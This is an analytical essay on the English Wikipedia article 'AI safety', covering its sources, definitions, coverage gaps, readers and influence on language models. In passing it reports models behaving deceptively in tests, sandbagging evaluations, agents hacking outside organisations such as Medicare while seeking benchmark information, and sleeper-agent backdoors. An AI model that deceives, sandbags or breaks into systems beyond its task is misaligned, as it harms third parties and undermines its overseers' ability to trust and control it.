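Whether the field is "particularly concerned" with existential risk depends on who belongs to it. The first footnote for that claim cites *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues. They studied AI safety from outside, as a community that produces knowledge in its own way, through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that ideas from effective altruism (a movement to do the most good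 with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to the field.

The paper supports the sentence, but it is also a critical work, meant to help outsiders evaluate the claims of a community whose moral convictions and research are closely linked. The article uses the paper's finding but omits its criticism, and in November 2026 the article's main text did not mention effective altruism. The other footnote cites the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a research agenda from inside the field and therefore poor evidence of the whole field's concerns.

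In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss what they call the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They observe that many researchers and organisations speak of AI safety more narrowly, in terms of catastrophes from future systems, and argue that this is a mistake. In their view, work on bias, misinformation or privacy is continuous with the work usually treated as central, and each effort to reduce harm should be judged on its merits.

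The article's first sentence is close to the Safety Conception, while its sentence on existential risk uses the narrower meaning. "Hazards to workers" and the criticism of language models clearly belonged under the broad definition. However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are partly recommending how people should use the term. An encyclopedia has to report how people actually use it, so their argument alone cannot settle what Wikipedia should include.

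In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed the research literature, concentrating on peer-reviewed papers, and found a great deal of practical work on present systems, including work on adversarial robustness and interpretability. They worry that tying the field to existential risk will shut out researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what safety work is, and turn people who doubt that risk against useful measures.

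The two accounts differ partly because of their methods. Ahmed and colleagues studied a community with its own forums and funders, where existential risk is a central concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied published papers, whose authors may not belong to that community or share its reasons. A researcher might work on adversarial examples, for instance, out of concern about extinction or about spam filters.

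Most of the article's technical part resembles the literature that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe, while its opening is closer to the community in Ahmed and colleagues' study. The sentence about existential risks would fit the neutral point of view rule better if it attributed the concern, for example "many researchers in the field are particularly concerned with existential risks", and if another sentence then covered those who define AI safety more broadly. In November 2026 the article cited neither of the 2025 papers, but it did cite another paper that Kirk-Giannini had co-written.

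### Counting the references

Readers can check complaints about the article's sources against its footnotes. The table sorts each numbered reference by the kind of source it cites, using the first work if a footnote contains two. A paper counts as a preprint if its footnote names no journal, conference or institution. A few references could reasonably go in a different category.

| Kind of source | May 2023 | November 2026 |
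|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences, mostly peer-reviewed | 36 (24%) | 78 (31%) |
| Preprints | 43 (28%) | 21 (8%) |
| Companies, institutes and advocacy groups | 33 (22%) | 48 (19%) |
| News and magazines | 17 (11%) | 67 (27%) |
| Governments and international bodies | 8 (5%) | 16 (6%) |
| Forums | 1 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Books, theses, videos, personal and event pages | 15 (10%) | 17 (7%) |
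| Total | 153 | 248 |

In May 2023 preprints were the largest group. Together with forum posts and organisations' own publications, they made up half of the list. By November 2026 the combined share of these three groups had fallen to 28%.

Much of the improvement is in how sources are labelled. Of the 43 preprint footnotes in the May 2023 copy, 24 cite works that the later list credits to a journal or conference, and these account for more than half of the increase in the first row. Editors had found the published versions and in most cases did not need to change the claims. Many of the early citations were therefore careless rather than unsound, and a critic who counted arXiv links would have overestimated how much of the article lacked outside review.

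The growth in news coverage answers part of the complaint about insiders, because reporters are usually independent of the researchers they write about. But reporters are less reliable on technical detail, as the footnote on the Tempe crash showed.

Peer review does not guarantee independence either, since specialists in a small field review one another's work. The clearest case is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the paper behind the July 2023 complaint. The article's main text cited it five times in May 2023 and six times in November 2026, still as a preprint.

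## The article in late 2026: what it covers, what it leaves out, and who relies on it

By late November 2026, the main text of "AI safety" was about 5,600 words. Governance took up nearly a third of it, and the passage on government action alone was longer than the parts on robustness and alignment combined. The shares below are approximate.

| Part | Share of text | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
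| Governance | 31% | Policy research, government action, companies' own rules, non-profits, autonomous weapons |
| History | 17% | Events from 1949 to September 2026 |
| Monitoring | 15% | Confidence estimates, misuse, transparency, trojans |
| Systemic safety | 11% | Cyber defence, institutional decisions, cooperation |
| Robustness | 7% | Adversarial examples, prompt injection, redundancy |
| Alignment | 7% | The excerpt from "AI alignment" |
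| Evaluations and guardrails | 6% | Tests of models, filters around models |
| Motivations | 4% | List of risks, expert opinion |
| Opening | 3% | Definition and summary |

### What editors added

About 1,100 of these words, a fifth of the text, were not in the March 2026 copy of *AI safety*. The most useful addition covers safety evaluations, which test the risk a model poses. It distinguishes tests of what a model produces from tests of how access to a model changes what people do. Its example is a 2024 test by Apollo Research in which models behaved deceptively 0.3% to 10% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

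This part also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid raising concern, so a low score no longer shows that it lacks the ability. The article says that more sophisticated evaluations can measure whether a model recognises a test, but it doesn't mention that a model might recognise those evaluations too. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models "before deployment". If the editor meant the joint exercise that the two companies published in August 2025, the phrase is wrong, because those models were already on public release.

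Another new paragraph proposes redundancy: several independently trained models do the same task, and the system combines their answers by vote. Suppose three models each give a wrong answer with probability p, their errors are independent, and any two wrong answers agree. The majority is then wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 5%, this is about 0.7%. But models with similar training often fail on the same inputs, a limit the article doesn't mention. In the 2013 paper that the article cites for its ostrich example, Szegedy and colleagues found that an altered image could also fool a second network trained on different data.

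Guardrails are filters and rules that developers put around a model to block unwanted inputs or outputs. The article covers them in three places. The governance part names products from Nvidia, Meta, Preamble and Anthropic, as it did in March. By November the robustness part also had sentences on such tools. These name no company, but they cite the same sources that the governance part cites for three of the products. A third passage gives a classification by the consulting firm McKinsey, with categories such as appropriateness and regulatory compliance.

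None of these passages covers how often a guardrail fails. According to the governance part, the products "ensure outputs adhere to predefined principles", which sounds like a vendor's claim. In the March copy, the footnote on prompt injection cites a news story whose headline has a warning from Britain's cyber security agency that such attacks might "never be properly mitigated".

The newer material on government is mostly about the United States. By March 2026 editors had added President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which discouraged states from regulating AI and urged Congress to override them. By November they had added an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The article omits that the audits don't start until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). It mentions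 the earlier California and New York laws only for contrast, without naming them or describing their requirements.

According to a longer passage on nuclear weapons, a section of a US defence act "mandates" that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section is labelled a "Sense of Congress" in its title, which normally means it expresses an opinion and is not binding, so "mandates" is probably too strong.

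### News in the history section

The history section devotes more words to recent news than to research. It covers 77 years in about 970 words, about 270 of them on 2026. The three technical research agendas it mentions, from 2016, 2018 and 2021, get about 70 words in total. It lists no later research agenda or experiment, although it describes the first International AI Safety Report, a 2025 review of existing evidence.

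Some of that news belongs there. OpenAI's agents hacked outside organisations, including Australia's Medicare, while looking for information about a benchmark, and Anthropic found three cases of its own models compromising other organisations' systems. These incidents are direct evidence about whether developers can contain their models, and a history written ten years from now would probably include them.

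The length of the account of September 2026 is harder to justify. It covers Jacob Coxon's resignation and criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, a former British minister's proposal for a treaty, promises from two chief executives, and a non-binding declaration by 20 countries and the European Union. It leaves out Hubinger's judgment that current models are low-risk, which the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026). Without this, readers may think his warning is about the models they already use.

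Dario Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access appears twice, in the history section and under evaluations. Only the second passage mentions that he also called for slower development. Different editors may have added the story separately, as often happens when many people update a page from the news.

### What is missing

The main text never mentions the AI Act, the European Union's principal law on AI. The EU appears only as a signatory of two international documents. Because the article covers governments at such length, this is its most serious omission, and it leaves readers with a mostly American and British picture of regulation.

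The article describes the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the October 2025 update or the second edition, from February 2026. The opening says that the United States and Britain each established an AI Safety Institute in 2023. It does not say that both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 and dropped the word "safety".

The technical parts have aged more. The examples of interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model, date from 2020 to 2022. One is a neuron in the CLIP model that responds to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and text. Such clear cases are unusual because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The article doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, which many researchers used from 2023 to address this problem. These are additional networks that represent a model's internal activity as a much larger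 set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

The article lists scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check, but does not explain it or link to it. The newest technical experiments that the article dates are from 2024, including Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survived standard safety training.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules may explain part of this imbalance, because enforcing them can leave an article on a fast-moving science more current on news than on research. When a company's agents break into a hospital or a chief executive calls for a slowdown, newspapers publish independent reports the same day. A new interpretability result may exist only as a preprint or a post on a company's website for a year or more, and an editor who adds it risks a dispute like the one in 2021.

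### Readers and citations

Wikipedia's public page-view tool shows traffic for individual articles, but published analyses mostly cover the whole site or broad subjects. Pew Research Center (2026), citing Wikimedia Foundation figures, reported that human page views fell by roughly 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and to search engines that answer questions with AI summaries. Pew also reported that bots, including web crawlers and AI agents, accounted for more than 88 billion views in 2025.

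The decline in views varies by subject. An analysis in The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, used monthly views from January 2016 to March 2026 for 5,000 articles sampled from an editors' list of 39,707 important ones. Views of mathematics, physical sciences and technology had fallen by 43% to 85%, while biographies and geography had lost less than 10% in half of the eight languages studied. The order of subjects was almost the same in all eight. "AI safety" is closest to the technology group, but public interest in AI grew over the same decade, so the article's traffic may have risen.

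Few papers, courses or official documents are known to cite the article, but two papers from 2025 do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* lists it as a reference. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* uses it as evidence of how people define the field, quoting the article's first sentence for the broad definition and its sentence on existential risks for the narrower one.

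This is a reasonable use of an encyclopedia, since the question is how people use a term. But the second sentence was not in the article in February 2024, so it was at most 15 months old when the paper appeared in May 2025. The paper may therefore have treated one editor's addition as evidence of how people in the field see it. If Wikipedia later cited the paper to support that sentence, the citation would be circular.

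A copy of the Japanese Wikipedia's article, *AI安全性*, stored in September 2024 closely followed the English opening and included the statement on existential risk. This narrows the date of the English addition to between February and September 2024. Later corrections to the English text do not reach such translations unless somebody repeats them there.

### Training data and chatbot answers

Many people now get Wikipedia's content through a chatbot, either because the model was trained on Wikipedia or because it looks up articles while answering. The best-documented figures on training are old. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, reports that Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.6% of the data. Wikipedia made up 3% of the training mix, so the model was trained on all of it about 3.4 times, but on less than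 half of the largest web collection. *The Pile*, an open dataset from the same year, included the English Wikipedia three times.

OpenAI has not published the equivalent figures for GPT-4 or GPT-5, and the other leading companies also keep their training mixtures private, so Wikipedia's weight in the best models of 2026 is unknown. This report also has no reliable figure for how often chatbots cite Wikipedia. One Wikipedia contributor wrote in 2025 that models cite it heavily when they search the web, but this was a personal impression.

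A chatbot that opens "AI safety" reads the current text, so it can pick up a correction immediately, but a model that learned an error in training may repeat it until a developer trains a replacement.

Language models also influence Wikipedia. Huang, Xu and colleagues estimated in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that language models had affected Wikipedia articles by about 1% in certain categories. Their simulations suggest that chatbots that look up their answers could become less accurate if language models contaminate the pages those chatbots consult. At 1%, this is mostly a future risk, and the estimate is not specific to articles on AI.

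### Can a few edits change a model?

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck tested the influence of Wikipedia editing in *Small edits, large models* (2026). They studied Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that had made 125 edits about animal welfare to about 115 articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. They wrote 80 questions on animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's policy is, and 90 general questions about the same subjects, such as how many stores the supermarket has.

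The first experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. For each passage and each question, the researchers calculated how training on it would change the model's weights. If a passage and a question would change the weights in similar directions, the passage is a plausible influence on the answer. The researchers compared 36 passages on animal welfare with 36 others from the same articles, so chance would give each group half of the top places. The welfare passages took 68% of the top five places and 64% of the top 15 on welfare questions, and about half on general questions.

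For the second experiment, they trained a smaller model on 118 edited articles and 118 unrelated ones, then estimated how its predictions would change without each document. They repeated this with five random training orders. The ten most influential documents for welfare questions were edited articles every time, compared with about five of the top ten for general questions.

In the third experiment, they trained one copy of the small model on the welfare passages and another on the unrelated text, then measured perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

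perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Lower scores are better. On welfare text, the original model, which was trained on neither set of passages, scored 11.9, and the copy trained on welfare passages scored 8.4. That training raised the typical probability of the correct next token from about 8% to 12%. The other copy scored 12.4.

The results are clear, but the last two experiments mostly confirm that a model gets better at the kind of text it was just trained on. The edited articles made up half of the additional training data in the second experiment, and passages from them made up all of it for one copy of the model in the third. They would be a tiny fraction of a leading model's training data. The first experiment is more informative because it compares passages from the same articles, but it measures similarity of influence without removing the edits from the original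 training data.

The researchers conclude that the edits have shaped leading models, though they acknowledge that they measured predictions and not a chatbot's replies in conversation. They estimate that the larger scale of leading models might dilute the effect 15 to 30 times, but lower that to two to five times because datasets repeat Wikipedia and other websites contain the same facts. Nobody has tested that estimate on a leading model. The presence of the same facts on other websites also weakens the case for Wikipedia's influence, because a model could have learned them there.

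There are other reasons to doubt that the finding applies to "AI safety". The edits that ranked highest most consistently contained concrete details on narrow subjects, such as a restaurant chain's commitment to phase out eggs from caged hens. Models can learn about AI safety from thousands of papers, news stories and forum posts, and developers also train them directly on how to discuss it, so a general sentence in one article probably has little effect. Models are more likely to repeat a specific error that few other pages contradict, such as a wrong founding date.

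### Who should edit

In 2025 two people who had written the first Wikipedia article on "Mechanistic interpretability" urged others in AI safety to fill similar gaps. They called Wikipedia a first stop for journalists, policy staff and curious students, and described writing for it as "field-building" (work that helps a research field grow) that takes few resources. They also thought having an article made a field more credible to outsiders. One reader warned that a rush of enthusiastic newcomers might break Wikipedia's rules, or appear to, and make matters worse.

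A complaint about poor sources and conflicts of interest then appeared on the article's talk page. David Gerard, who had objected to preprints in "AI control problem" in 2021, commented there and referred to the authors' post. Another contributor, who had written much of the article before the post appeared, said that editors were removing material because it cited arXiv papers, even ones widely cited in the field. The contributor now preferred to stay out of the dispute and write something separate. This is only one contributor's account, and the removals may have followed the sourcing rules, but Wikipedia risked losing someone who could explain a difficult subject.

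There is good evidence that editing Wikipedia influences its readers. Thompson and Hanley found in 2017 that scientific papers gained citations after editors added them to Wikipedia as references. Also in 2017, Hinnosaar and colleagues added about two paragraphs and a photograph to Wikipedia pages on cities, and overnight stays in those cities rose by about 9% in the tourist season compared with similar cities. Specialists are also most likely to notice that an example is wrong or ten years old.

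The same evidence is an argument against organised editing. If a few paragraphs can change where people travel or what scientists cite, a group that chooses which facts to add can shift opinion even when every fact is true, because readers cannot see the facts it left out. One experienced editor has also warned advocates that recruiting on outside forums can lead to accusations of canvassing, and that talking about noble goals or page views makes other editors more suspicious.

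Individual corrections suit the faults in "AI safety" better. A lawyer could supply a paragraph on the AI Act, and an interpretability researcher could use someone else's published review to replace the Spider-Man example. Either could propose the change on the talk page, disclose any connection and let an uninvolved editor decide.
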